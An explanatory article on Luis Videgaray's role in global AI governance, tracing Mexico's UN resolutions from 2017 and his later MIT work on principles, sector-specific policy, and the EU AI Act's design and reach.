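# Luis Videgaray on global AI governance and international coordination

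## Mexico takes AI to the United Nations, 2016–2018

Global AI governance is the effort by governments, international organisations and companies to agree on how people should build and use artificial intelligence (AI), a technology that crosses borders easily. It ranges from loose statements of values to enforceable law, and most of it dates from after 2016. Luis Videgaray Caso, a Mexican economist and former politician, came to the subject early. He has a doctorate in economics from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and he served as Mexico's finance minister from 2012 to 2016 and as its foreign minister in 2017 and 2018. In 2019 he returned to MIT, where he directs a project on AI policy. His public record on AI begins during his time as foreign minister, when he tried to get the United Nations General Assembly to take the technology seriously.

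### Five kinds of document

Much of the argument about international AI rules is about what a given document can oblige anyone to do. A national AI strategy sets out a government's own plans for matters such as research funding, education and the use of AI in public services, and it can't be enforced in court. In an April 2024 Princeton webinar hosted by the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier, Videgaray said he thought such strategies had done very little for regulation, though in some countries they had changed public spending and the state's own use of AI.

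Principles are statements of what AI systems should be like, for instance fair or transparent. The best known are the 2019 principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies. Videgaray told the webinar's audience to read the word "principles" as "desires". Principles bind no one, so their drafters can ask for everything without having to say which aim takes priority when two conflict.

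A General Assembly resolution expresses a position shared by UN member states, each of which has one vote, but it does not legally require them to regulate. The Assembly can, however, instruct the UN's own bodies to hold a meeting, write a report or set up a panel, and nearly all the practical effect of Mexico's initiative came about in this way. A national law binds people and companies within the country's jurisdiction, and regulators and courts can enforce it. A treaty binds only the states that ratify it, and those states usually have to pass their own laws before it applies to companies.

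### From expert meeting to resolution

Mexico convened the initiative's first meeting of experts in Mexico City in December 2016, a few weeks before Videgaray became foreign minister, according to *Rapid Technological Change, Artificial Intelligence, Automation and their policy implications*, a note by the Permanent Mission of Mexico to the United Nations. A United Nations report, apparently of that meeting, described the effects of technological change on development as being as complex as those of environmental change, and recommended that the UN discuss the subject regularly.

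By the following September, the request had become a minor part of government policy. The Government of Mexico's *Position Paper of Mexico* for the new Assembly session covered Security Council reform, drugs, disarmament and migration at length. In a short entry on science and technology, the government said it would press the UN to study how AI and automation would affect employment, and it asked for "a space for discussion and policy recommendations". When Videgaray addressed the Assembly that month, he had a more urgent subject, because an earthquake had hit Mexico City two days earlier. In *Intervención del Secretario de Relaciones Exteriores de México*, Videgaray (2017) discussed the rescue work and distrust of international cooperation. He did not mention AI, and he mentioned robots and automation only once, as a cause of job losses and therefore of the public's fear of an open world.

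In October Mexico presented a draft resolution. It also organised a core group of interested states, which had 25 members by the end of 2017. Mexico's own account, published in the UN magazine *UN Chronicle* (United Nations, 2018), gives the membership as 34 a year later. The Assembly adopted the text by consensus on 22 December 2017 as resolution 72/242, on the impact of rapid technological change on the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 aims for 2030 that member states had agreed in 2015. Videgaray later spoke of 35 co-sponsors, while the catalogue entry for the draft, the UN General Assembly's *Impact of rapid technological change* (2017), lists Mexico and 36 others, among them Brazil, Canada, France, Kenya and the United Kingdom.

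The UN General Assembly's official record of the session, *75ª sesión plenaria* (2017), records that afternoon's debate. Mexico's ambassador, Juan José Gómez Camacho, said that AI was leading the world into a new industrial revolution. He added that the resolution aimed only to understand and deal with the effects of technological development, not to limit or regulate it. Other delegations were polite but wary. The EU wanted the discussion to continue in existing forums to avoid duplication. Japan's delegate recalled that Mexico's original draft had proposed a new expert group, which the negotiators had replaced with a single session at an existing forum. The United States joined the consensus but said that the subject did not deserve a separate track in the Assembly.

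The remaining provisions were modest. In the resolution, translated into Japanese by the UN's Tokyo office as *持続可能な開発目標の達成に関する急速な科学技術の変化の影響* (2018), the UN General Assembly encouraged governments to keep considering the effects of rapid technological change and to develop national strategies. Its requests to UN bodies were more concrete. It asked the Technology Facilitation Mechanism, which links UN agencies with outside scientists and companies, to present findings at a forum in New York in June 2018. It also asked the Commission on Science and Technology for Development, an intergovernmental body in Geneva, to give the matter "due consideration" within its existing mandate and budget. One result was a report by the Secretary-General, the Commission's *The impact of rapid technological change on sustainable development* (2019).

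According to the United Nations' *Expert Group Meeting on Rapid Technological Change, Artificial Intelligence, Automation* (2018), participants at a second expert meeting in Mexico City in April 2018 judged that technology could affect societies more pervasively than climate change by 2030. They wanted a periodic UN report, an inventory of public policies, and perhaps a network of "observatories" at universities and laboratories to supply current information. Mexico then co-chaired the June forum with Japan. In a note for a side event there, the Permanent Mission of Mexico to the United Nations went a little further than the ambassador had in December, citing a need for "regulations and agreements". The note also stated that AI had already automated 58% of jobs, which was far from true.

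### The speech of 18 October 2018

On 18 October 2018, Videgaray opened the Assembly's debate on the subject on behalf of Mexico. In his speech, *Intervención del Secretario de Relaciones Exteriores, Dr. Luis Videgaray Caso* (Videgaray, 2018), he first asked the UN for help with a caravan of Honduran migrants nearing the Mexican border, then made a three-step argument about technology.

Videgaray began by saying that the world was changing exponentially while public policy develops linearly. On this view, governments fall further behind each year even if they work steadily, so waiting for the effects to become clear is itself a harmful choice. He wanted states to anticipate harm and reduce it in time.

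He said that new technologies, and AI in particular, posed an "evolutionary and existential" challenge to humanity. He did not describe how a catastrophe might happen, and his worked example was economic. Mexican officials had gone through the development goals one by one, listing good and bad effects of each technology. They found that AI could raise firms' productivity, cut their costs and free capital for innovation, but could also abruptly destroy millions of jobs. He described optimists who expected better health and greater human abilities, and pessimists who saw a threat to human survival, but he took neither side. He said the outcome depends on decisions that people have yet to make.

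Videgaray concluded that because AI affects everyone, humanity has to make those decisions jointly, and that the UN and its General Assembly are therefore the most important forum for leading and guiding the debate.

The last step of the argument is the weakest. Universality is a good reason to hold a discussion in the Assembly, where a country without a single AI company has the same vote as the United States, but it does not show that the Assembly can decide anything in time. If public policy is too slow for the technology, a body of more than 190 governments that prefers to work by consensus is likely to be slower still. For example, Mexico had just lost its expert group in the 2017 negotiations because of worries about overlapping agendas. Videgaray did not address this problem in the speech.

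He asked for little compared with the danger he described. He wanted the Assembly to raise awareness, invited states to share their experience, and asked the UN system to help countries use the new technologies for development "without limiting or slowing innovation". He also urged support for a second Mexican resolution, then under negotiation. He did not propose a treaty, a regulator or any binding rule. One sensible explanation is that few governments had any AI policy in 2018 (he said Mexico's new strategy put it among the first ten), and states that do not yet understand a subject are not ready to negotiate duties about it. Still, someone who took the word "existential" literally could fairly have expected him to ask for more.

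Other speakers that day differed over how much governing the UN should do. According to a summary by the IISD (2018), a research institute that follows UN meetings, the Assembly's president, María Fernanda Espinosa, called for "robust regulatory frameworks" for AI. India wanted a serious discussion of whether some areas needed international governance. Turkey and South Korea saw the UN as a platform for building awareness and developing good models that countries could use in their own regulation. The EU raised concerns about jobs, privacy and security and pointed to the data protection rules it had set for all companies operating within its borders. Together with its 2017 request that discussion stay in existing forums, this suggests that the EU made binding rules itself and looked to the UN for an exchange of views. Videgaray's actual requests were close to the EU's position, although his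 language was more alarmed.

### Did the UN reject the initiative?

In the 2024 webinar, Videgaray gave a rather different account of 2017. According to Brunnermeier and Videgaray's transcript, he recalled speaking at the UN to an almost empty room. He said the initiative "was rejected in 2017" because people there did not consider the term "artificial intelligence" serious, and to many of them it sounded like *The Terminator*.

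Taken literally, this cannot be right about the initiative as a whole. He described its purpose as promoting best practice and sharing knowledge, especially for poorer countries. That is a fair description of resolution 72/242, which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote. His memory of the vocabulary is better supported. The term "artificial intelligence" appears nowhere in the resolution, which needed everybody's consent. The closest passage is one on labour markets, in which the Assembly acknowledged the disruptive potential of new technologies, above all "automation". Mexico had, however, used the term in its position paper that September, and its ambassador used it while presenting the resolution.

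That pattern is consistent with an objection to the term but does not prove one. None of the delegates who spoke on 22 December complained about AI or science fiction; they worried about duplication, money and intellectual property. The agenda item that the General Assembly had opened for Mexico's proposal was also already titled "Impact of exponential technological change on sustainable development and peace". If diplomats laughed at "artificial intelligence", they probably did so in private, before the formal item existed. A remark by Gómez Camacho is faint evidence of a struggle over wording. He told the General Assembly that the world outside expected answers free of bureaucratic inertia and "agreed language", the stock phrases that diplomats carry over from one text to the next. In the title, "exponential" became "rapid" and "peace" was dropped. The expert group was dropped too.

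The most likely explanation is that Videgaray conflated a cool reception, a term that was dropped, an expert group that the negotiators cut, and a resolution that passed in a reduced form. His account is weak evidence of what the Assembly decided, though it is good evidence of how the episode felt to him. If there was a taboo, it was short-lived. The Assembly adopted Mexico's second resolution, 73/17, on 26 November 2018, in Videgaray's last week as minister. According to the account in the United Nations magazine, this one refers to AI specifically.

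### The UN route since 2018

Mexico continued the effort without Videgaray. Resolution 73/17 invited the president of the UN General Assembly to convene a high-level debate and kept the topic on a future agenda. The Assembly adopted another resolution in 2021, followed by *Impact of rapid technological change* (2023). In March 2024, a month before Videgaray told his *Terminator* story, it adopted a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems" for development.

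Mexico's August 2025 draft, the UN General Assembly's *Impact of rapid technological change* (2025), has several paragraphs on the governance of AI, whereas in 2017 the Assembly's closest reference to AI was "automation". The draft calls for a "risk-based approach" with full representation of developing countries, and assigns the UN "an important role" in "shaping, enabling and supporting" international governance. It still uses "encourages", "urges" and "calls upon" when addressing states. Even on data protection, where it comes nearest to asking for law, it calls on states only to "consider" adopting or keeping legislation.

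The 2017 resolution had passed without a vote, but agreement became harder as the text grew longer. The catalogue entry for resolution 79/334, the UN General Assembly's *Impact of rapid technological change* (2025), records a vote on 5 September 2025 of 157 in favour, 2 against and 1 abstention.

By then, the UN's main work on AI had moved to two new bodies. Member states had promised both in the non-binding Global Digital Compact of September 2024, and the General Assembly created them in August 2025 by resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. It must summarise existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI in a yearly report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. The panel does not cover military uses. It cannot inspect laboratories or compel companies to hand over data. In this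 respect it resembles the expert group that Mexico gave up in 2017, though it has a firmer mandate and a narrower subject.

Governments, companies, researchers and civil society discuss such findings and compare their policies at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027, with the panel's report as an input. The Dialogue can show where governments agree, and it includes countries that belong to none of the smaller groups, but it cannot adopt rules that bind them. The United States, which has the most advanced AI companies, opposed even the panel. It was one of two states that voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, while 117 voted in favour.

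## From shared principles to practical policy, 2019–2022

Videgaray returned to MIT in July 2019 to study how rivalry between states affects the way people develop and use AI, and what governments could do about it. He became director of the new MIT AI Policy for the World Project, which MIT's business school and new college of computing ran together. According to MIT News' *Visiting lecturer to spearhead project exploring the geopolitics of artificial intelligence*, the project was to last a year and end with a report recommending actions for governments, businesses, international organisations and universities.

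More than 20 countries had AI strategies by then, and Videgaray thought they had all overlooked geopolitics. He set democratic values, diversity and inclusion, and de-escalation as the project's guiding principles. On democracy, he worried that some governments were adopting AI for social control, and that a country with no real limits on the use of personal data might gain a competitive edge. De-escalation followed from the second worry, because governments that care more about winning than about privacy or bias each have a reason to drop their protections before their rivals do. He therefore disliked media talk of an AI "arms race", which he thought reflected a return to an adversarial world and would harm the technology's development.

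He complained that AI would affect every country, for good and ill, yet "many countries are not part of the discussion". Nine months earlier, he had told the General Assembly that the UN was the most important forum for that discussion, but now he treated it as one possible venue alongside American states and national governments. The project would also explore elements of possible international agreements, but would not draft any. This left a gap in the argument about arms races, because he did not suggest how governments could check on rivals they feared would cheat.

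Videgaray told an early version of the *Terminator* story in the same interview. He told MIT News that AI had gone from a "science-fiction" concept in his first year as foreign minister to a major political issue in his second. He said this less than two years after the events, so it is better evidence of how diplomats talked in 2017 than his 2024 recollection is.

The promised report does not seem to have appeared, perhaps partly because the pandemic closed MIT's campus in the spring of 2020, when Videgaray had also planned to hold a conference. He did give a public lecture at MIT on 19 February 2020, which The Boston Calendar's *Starr Forum* (2020) lists as "From Principles to Implementation: The Challenge of AI Policy Around the World". He spent much of the next three years on that subject.

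### What principles leave undecided

Videgaray made his case about principles most fully in the 2024 Princeton webinar. He said there were already more than 100 documents of AI principles, and that the OECD's 2019 document was perhaps the most influential. Markus' Academy's *The Race to Regulate AI* (2024), a summary of the webinar, lists the OECD's five headings as inclusive growth, human-centred values, explainability, safety and accountability. Videgaray does not object to any of these and expects most people to agree with them, but he finds no "trade-off reasoning" for cases where they conflict.

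His example was differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics or training a model without revealing whether any particular person is in the data. The designer puts enough random noise into the results that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. The designer chooses ε (epsilon), and a smaller value means more noise and stronger privacy.

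Videgaray said that this technique can make bias and discrimination worse. He did not explain how, but a simple example shows one way. Suppose a health ministry publishes the number of patients with some disease in each ethnic group and sets ε at 0.1. With the standard method, each published number will be wrong by 10 people on average. That is an error of 0.1% for a group with 10,000 patients but 20% for a group with 50, and officials who plan clinics from the figures will serve the smaller group badly. Something similar can happen when engineers train a model with this technique, because the noise hides rare patterns more easily than common ones.

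Videgaray's slides for a lecture in Barbados, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2024), list privacy and fairness next to each other among the OECD principles. A government can endorse both without deciding anything, but if it writes a law on health statistics, it has to decide how much noise to require. It could set ε at 1, which cuts the average error to one person but weakens everybody's privacy, or it could keep the stronger protection and accept less accurate figures for small groups.

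The behaviour of lobbyists supports him, since companies spend money on influencing a text when they expect it to cost them something. Asked about interest groups in the webinar, he said they had paid little attention to national strategies or even principles, because neither was binding, but were very active on the EU's AI Act. (The answer appears under the host's name in Brunnermeier and Videgaray's transcript, evidently by mistake.)

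Like principles, laws can be vague. Legislators often write words such as "appropriate" or "proportionate" into a law and leave the hard choice to a regulator or a judge. Videgaray expected American courts to settle much of how existing law applies to AI. But under a binding law, unlike a declaration, someone eventually has to decide a case.

### The AI Policy Forum

In late 2020 MIT's college of computing set up the AI Policy Forum to work on those choices. Its members wanted to give policymakers guidance for particular fields. In the launch text, the college's dean, Daniel Huttenlocher, said they were "not trying to develop another set of principles around AI". Videgaray was in the forum's leadership group by May 2021, and a year later MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *Q&A* (2022) named him as one of three co-leaders, with the computer scientists Aleksander Madry and Asu Ozdaglar.

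The Forum divided its work by sector. MIT researchers chaired task forces on finance and mobility, and later on health care, whose findings were to feed into a tool that governments could use to assess their own progress. According to MIT AeroAstro's press advisory *MIT researchers*, the organisers chose this structure because a country was unlikely to have a single AI policy and would instead have separate policies for the different ways people encounter AI. Videgaray's argument about trade-offs gives another reason, because nobody can say how much accuracy is worth giving up without knowing what the system is for.

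He made this point at the Forum's first symposium in May 2021. Government Technology's *From Principle to Practice* (2021) reports that he used medical diagnosis as his example. He said the best techniques for protecting personal data make models less accurate. That may be acceptable where little is at stake, but in diagnosis "losing accuracy might mean losing lives, literally". He added that a region with few doctors will accept a different risk of error than a country with many. He therefore argued that principles could be universal, but "the actual policies should be very context driven".

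Julie Bishop, a former Australian foreign minister on the Forum's steering committee, agreed that the principles were hard to apply. People disagree about what counts as fair, and what benefits individuals may harm society or the environment. But she put far more weight on common commitments. She argued that standards would hold only if they applied everywhere, because firms in a strict country could lose business to competitors in a lax one, or move there themselves. Her model was the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, though she acknowledged that countries had not followed it perfectly. She also said an AI agreement would require states to be open about their covert and military uses of AI.

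Bishop and Videgaray could both accept universal principles, but those would not solve the problem she described. If each country sets its own balance between privacy and accuracy, companies still have a reason to look for the easiest rules. The nuclear treaty counters this kind of evasion with specific duties and inspections, so her example supports binding rules. Videgaray's reply is more convincing for diagnostic tools, because a hospital can't move abroad to escape a rule, than for general-purpose models, which a company can train in one country and sell access to in many others.

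By 2022 he was applying the sector approach to finance. In MIT News' *Q&A*, published before the Forum's September summit, he gave the example of a bank that refuses someone a loan. The law in the United States and many other countries requires the bank to explain why, which is hard when the decision comes from a machine-learning model that its staff cannot interpret. If the bank bought the model from another firm, it is also unclear who is accountable for a mistake. At the summit, Gary Gensler, then the chief US securities regulator, warned that if many financial firms build on one AI system, its failure could matter as much as a stock exchange's.

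These are better questions than a list of principles can produce. Videgaray offered few answers, beyond suggesting that the industry might need new standards and tools. The Central Bank of Barbados' *The Future of AI Policy* reports that in his Barbados lecture two years later, he urged the government to make trade-offs "a central point of policy" and was still asking what framework it would use to settle them. The 2022 summit also had a panel on AI rules beyond national borders. According to the programme reproduced in OODA Loop's *From AI Principles to AI Practice at a Global Scale*, the organisers asked what room there was for international agreements or treaties. Videgaray was not on the panel, though he had set his MIT project much the same question in 2019.

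### What the OECD principles achieved

Principles have had more effect than Videgaray's word "desires" suggests. The G20, a group of large economies that includes non-OECD countries such as China and India, adopted AI principles based on the OECD's in 2019, within weeks of their publication. The OECD updated its text in 2023 and 2024, according to a slide presentation by Secihti, Mexico's science ministry. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that the OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, said at a session during the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026 that 50 countries now adhered to the text.

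The OECD's definition of an AI system has also spread, and the EU's AI Act uses a very similar one. Similar definitions make it easier for governments to compare their rules and for a company to tell whether several countries' laws apply to its product.

The most concrete result is a reporting scheme. In 2023 the G7, a smaller group of rich democracies, agreed on the Hiroshima code, a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD runs a framework for developers to publish reports on how they apply the code, including how they identify and manage risks. Cormann said that 25 organisations in nine countries had submitted reports. That is a small number, and developers face no penalty for ignoring the scheme. But the reports give outsiders more specific statements than "AI should be safe" to compare with a company's conduct.

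Cormann wanted governments to add shared reporting of AI incidents, and said that developers should occasionally pause to test and audit their systems. At the same session, Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, warned that standards would be merely "strong on paper" without the capacity to enforce them. Videgaray's objection still holds, since neither a common definition nor a voluntary report obliges anyone to choose between privacy and fairness. Principles have given governments a shared vocabulary and the start of a habit of disclosure, and convergence on anything more demanding would be harder without them.

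### The G20 changes direction

The G20's position has changed with its presidency, which rotates annually. Under South Africa in 2025, a statement from the digital ministers' meeting, published by the G20 Research Group, encouraged international cooperation on digital governance with an "inclusive, consensus-based approach". The United States took over for 2026. Before ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in September, a White House official said Washington would press them not to create new institutions for governing AI. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, reported that Canada planned to argue for a balance between innovation and public safety.

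The Americans largely got what they wanted. The ministers agreed on a statement and on the Carolina Principles, in which they call on countries to invest in basic research, help companies commercialise it and enable the adoption of trusted technology, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) describes the principles as non-binding guidelines that favour rules for individual sectors and discourage new AI regulators. El Economista's *Menos reglas y más data centers* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, wanted countries to reserve new regulation for truly novel situations. But he also said that adopting the principles did not mean harmonising legal systems or standardising regulators, according to Gökkoyun's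 *ABD'den G20 üyelerine teknolojide "ortak ilke" çağrısı* (2026).

The wording helps explain how France and Germany could agree to this, even though the EU's AI Act covers all sectors and created new regulators. In the passage that MeriTalk quotes, the principles favour existing sector-specific approaches only "where appropriate". The ministers also say in the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) that deployment should be "secure, reliable, trustworthy". A government can sign that whether it has strict rules or none, which is the weakness Videgaray identified in principles.

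The Carolina text also doesn't fit his account in another respect. The OECD's 2019 principles mostly describe what AI systems should be like, while the Carolina Principles describe how governments should behave and put promoting innovation first, so a non-binding text can evidently take a side. Stan argues that such wording matters even though the G20 can't compel anyone, because governments cite it when they act at home. They will also be able to cite the G20 for caution. Its finance ministers, meeting elsewhere in North Carolina that same week, backed investment in AI but called for responsible innovation and financial stability, according to CADE's *G20 supports digital innovation while calling for stronger safeguards* (2026). The G20's leaders are due to take up the subject in Miami in December 2026.

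In his published speeches, interviews and slides, Videgaray appears to have said nothing about the G20 as a forum for AI rules, although he represented Mexico, a member, as both finance and foreign minister. His Barbados slides mention it only in a heading, "OECD/G20 AI Principles". When Brunnermeier asked the audience of the 2024 webinar which kind of body should coordinate AI policy, 40% chose the G20 or the UN, 30% an arrangement in the style of the Geneva Conventions, and 16% the G7 or OECD. Videgaray did not comment on the result.

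## The EU AI Act and its reach beyond Europe, 2021–2026

The EU's AI Act is the largest attempt so far to turn principles into duties that a regulator can enforce. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed it in April 2021 as a single law for AI in every sector, with stricter rules for riskier uses. The Parliament and the Council of member governments then spent three years revising it. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, they added a chapter on general-purpose models, which have no single use to grade by risk. The final text came out in July 2024, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide by its research service, and its parts apply from different dates.

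The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The EU bans some practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. High-risk uses include marking exams, sorting job applications and deciding who gets a loan, and a company that sells such a system must manage its risks, keep records and use suitable training data. Chatbots have lighter duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine, and most other software has no new duties.

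The chapter on general-purpose models sets different rules, requiring developers to document how they built a model (Crum, 2025, *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*). If they used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it, they must also test it for serious risks and track serious incidents. Fines for most breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's annual turnover.

### Admiration and doubt

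In the April 2024 webinar, Videgaray praised the Act's goals and the long, well-structured debate behind it. Brunnermeier raised the possibility that Europe could pass such a law easily because it had few AI companies. Videgaray thought this too cynical. According to the transcript, he replied that Europe had not moved fast, and that the law rested on "a profound conviction around human rights" and the role of the state.

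His answer addresses speed better than motive. Governments can sincerely believe in rights and still find it easier to act on that belief when foreign companies bear most of the cost. Charles Mok, a researcher at Stanford University, gives the cynics some support in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* He reports that complaints about the Act's burden on start-ups come especially from France and Germany, which have their own AI companies to protect.

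Videgaray had "significant concerns" of his own about the Act. Lawmakers had needed to amend the text to account for generative AI before they adopted it, and he expected it to take effect only after another two years, while the technology kept changing. He said it was an open question whether the Act would work and that there were "reasons to be pessimistic".

The timetable has since slipped further. Companies were waiting for official European technical standards, because a company that follows one can presume it complies with the matching part of the Act. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's guide, the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard only in October 2026. By then the Parliament and Council had amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the rules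 for high-risk uses such as credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028, more than seven years after the original proposal.

The amendments also simplify the duties of smaller organisations and ban AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, according to *EU AI Act implementation*, an article from the European research project ALFIE. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and says the EU has only given itself more time.

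All this supports Videgaray's pessimism about timing, but it does not show that the law has failed. The first bans have applied since February 2025, and in August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. The delay arose because the standards bodies did not work out in time what the law required in practice, which is slightly different from Videgaray's fear that the technology would overtake the law.

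### The lawmaker's choices

Videgaray thinks anyone drafting an AI law faces the same few choices. In May 2022 he described three of them to MIT News: whether the rules are binding, whether they cover all sectors or one at a time, and whether they govern what goes into a system or what comes out. By 2024 he had added the choice between creating new regulators and using existing ones.

Videgaray described how countries differ on binding AI rules, without saying that every country needs an AI law. He said China was the first country he knew of to enact one, and he called it a misconception that China gains an advantage from having no regulation. He said India, South Korea and Israel had chosen not to legislate.

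A horizontal law covers AI in all sectors, while vertical laws deal separately with banking, health, education and so on. Videgaray said that horizontal laws attract political attention more easily, but that vertical rules perhaps have "a lot more practical merit". This fits the AI Policy Forum's work by sector. Two of his American examples were also vertical, since Colorado regulates insurers' use of AI and New York City regulates its use in hiring. The EU's horizontal law resembles vertical ones in that it defines high risk largely by listing fields of use, such as education, employment and policing. The duties it imposes are horizontal, because they are much the same for software that marks exams as for software that grades borrowers.

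On enforcement, he contrasted the EU's new AI Office with the American reliance on courts and existing agencies, without stating a preference. The EU also relies partly on existing agencies. According to Crum, the AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities check high-risk systems. For banks, those authorities are normally their existing supervisors.

### The refused loan

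Videgaray considers the choice between regulating inputs and regulating outcomes the critical one. His example was again a bank that uses AI to decide on loans. Under input regulation, the law governs the data, on the theory that clean, balanced and representative data will produce fair decisions. He said this was essentially the European approach. Under outcome regulation, the bank may not discriminate, whether or not it uses AI. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders, was then regulating outcomes with laws older than AI.

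Suppose that 1,000 people from each of two ethnic groups apply for loans, with similar records of repaying debt, and the bank approves 600 from one group and 420 from the other. Even if the bank removed ethnicity from its data and checked that both groups appear in the right proportions, its model may have learned to mark down postcodes where the second group mostly lives. Those checks on the inputs would miss the problem, but someone who examines the outcomes will see approval rates of 60% and 42% and ask the bank to justify the gap. In the 2022 interview, Videgaray compared examining outcomes to the American doctrine of disparate impact, under which a lender may have to defend a policy that looks neutral but hurts one group more.

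The explanation a bank owes a refused borrower can also be an outcome. Videgaray said the US authorities had told banks that "the algorithm is saying so" is not an acceptable reason. The regulator doesn't need to know how the model works to enforce this. The bank must either find a model it can explain or stop using one for that decision.

Videgaray prefers to regulate outcomes mainly because the technology changes so fast that lawmakers struggle to define the inputs they are regulating. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations illustrates the problem. It measures training computation, an input that stands in for a model's abilities, and Crum points to the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that developers can build very capable models on a smaller scale. But Videgaray's description of the Act is too narrow for high-risk systems, because the Act also requires accuracy and robustness, which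 are outcomes.

Rules on outcomes have their own weakness, since someone has to check the outcomes. A person who is refused a loan can rarely see the bank's approval rates for other applicants, so enforcement depends largely on the regulator. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The order did not change lending law, but it gave a bank with the figures above less reason to worry about them.

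### The scissors analogy

Videgaray made a broader case for regulating outcomes by comparing AI to scissors, which are also a general-purpose technology. Cooks, tailors and surgeons use scissors, and an attacker can kill with them. The law punishes murder and holds surgeons liable for bad practice rather than regulating scissors themselves, so legislators don't have to anticipate every use. AI has far more possible uses, which makes listing them in advance correspondingly harder.

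He said that the analogy holds only up to a point, because AI is much more complex and nobody fully understands why it behaves as it does. He saw this as another reason not to regulate AI from the inside. He recalled that Alessandro Volta invented the battery in 1800 but published a completely wrong explanation of it, so a law based on his theory would have regulated the wrong thing.

The argument works well for the refused loan, where the law already defines the wrong, a court can identify the bank, and the bank can afford to pay. It works badly for very large harms. Suppose a developer has assets of $10 billion, and its model has a 1% chance of helping someone cause $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it owns, so its expected liability is only $100 million. If liability is its only motive, it will spend no more than that on precautions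 worth far more to society. And if the damage includes deaths, compensation comes too late for the people killed. For much the same reasons, governments license medicines and aircraft before anyone gets hurt, even though their makers are also liable for harm.

Sometimes existing law does not cover the harm, or victims cannot detect it. One reason the European Commission gives for the Act is that existing legislation offers some protection but is insufficient, since people often cannot find out why a system reached a decision and so cannot tell whether it treated them unfairly. The 2026 ban on "nudification" apps is another example of lawmakers targeting a tool. A defender of the scissors approach could fairly reply that lawmakers might have made it a crime to produce the images instead. Still, someone has to notice the new harm and pass that law, and the first victims may have no remedy in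 the meantime.

AI agents raise a further difficulty because, unlike scissors, they can act without a person controlling them. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Kang Ji-won, a South Korean lawyer, warned that her country lacks adequate procedures for assigning responsibility and compensating victims when an AI system's own actions cause an accident. If courts cannot determine who is liable, a liability rule gives nobody a reason to be careful.

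The scissors analogy also conflicts with Videgaray's 2018 speech. There he wanted states to anticipate harm because policy always lags behind technology, whereas a murder law applies only after someone has died. He could reconcile the two positions by supporting a rule that requires companies to test for bad outcomes before release. A bank, for example, could run its model on old applications and compare the approval rates before using it on customers. Such a rule would still concern outcomes, but it would apply before anyone was harmed. It is compatible with his loan example but not with the scissors analogy, and he did not discuss it in the webinar.

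### How European rules spread

Scholars call the influence of EU law outside the EU the "Brussels effect," a term the legal scholar Anu Bradford introduced in 2012. In its de facto form, companies apply EU rules to their products worldwide. In its de jure form, other governments copy the rules into their own law. Videgaray gave an example of the de jure form in the webinar when he said that the European law had inspired Brazil's bill, though he did not use the term "Brussels effect."

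The de facto form occurs when a company that has built a product to comply with EU law sells it everywhere instead of building a less restricted version for other markets. A company will do this if a second version would cost more to develop and maintain than it would bring in. That is likely when the rules affect an early stage of development, such as training, because making two versions then means doing much of the work twice, but unlikely when the rules require only a label on a screen, which the company can switch off outside Europe.

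Three months before ChatGPT's release, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) forecast in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that parts of the Act would spread both through companies and through other countries' laws. They expected companies to follow EU rules abroad for medical devices and some systems that manage workers, and thought this possible for foundation models. They considered it less likely for credit scoring, because lending markets tend to be regional. On that forecast, the Act's protections for a borrower in Madrid would probably not extend to one in Mexico City. They expected countries that trade heavily with the EU to be the most likely to copy the Act, and thought China more likely to do so than the United States.

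Crum is more sceptical. The EU's 2018 data protection law, the GDPR, spread partly because running separate services for each region was inefficient for a few large internet platforms. He argues that companies can adapt AI applications to each market more easily and that customers can swap one model for another. Much of the Act also sets procedures and leaves the standards for later, so other governments have little finished text to copy. He expects them to watch one another and borrow selectively, which is close to Videgaray's view that varied national approaches are useful experiments.

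Crum's point about markets is stronger for applications than for base models. Videgaray thought closed, very large models probably had an edge because of economies of scale. If he is right, a few companies will each find it expensive to build a second version, which would favor a de facto effect.

Mok sees politics as the bigger obstacle. The United States and China treat AI as a contest, and many governments want national models trained on their own languages, so access to the European market is a weaker incentive for them than it once was. He wants the EU to stop relying on the size of its market and take the lead in international bodies.

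The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, objects to the EU's influence itself. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (January 2026) calls this influence "regulatory imperialism" that imposes costs on poorer countries. Its best evidence concerns data protection, where the EU allows personal data to flow freely only to countries whose laws it judges equivalent to its own, a condition the AI Act does not contain. ITIF also says that conformity with the EU is "no longer essential", which is hard to reconcile with coercion. If AI companies have withheld or delayed services in Europe, as ITIF claims, they are treating Europe as a separate market, which is evidence against a de facto effect.

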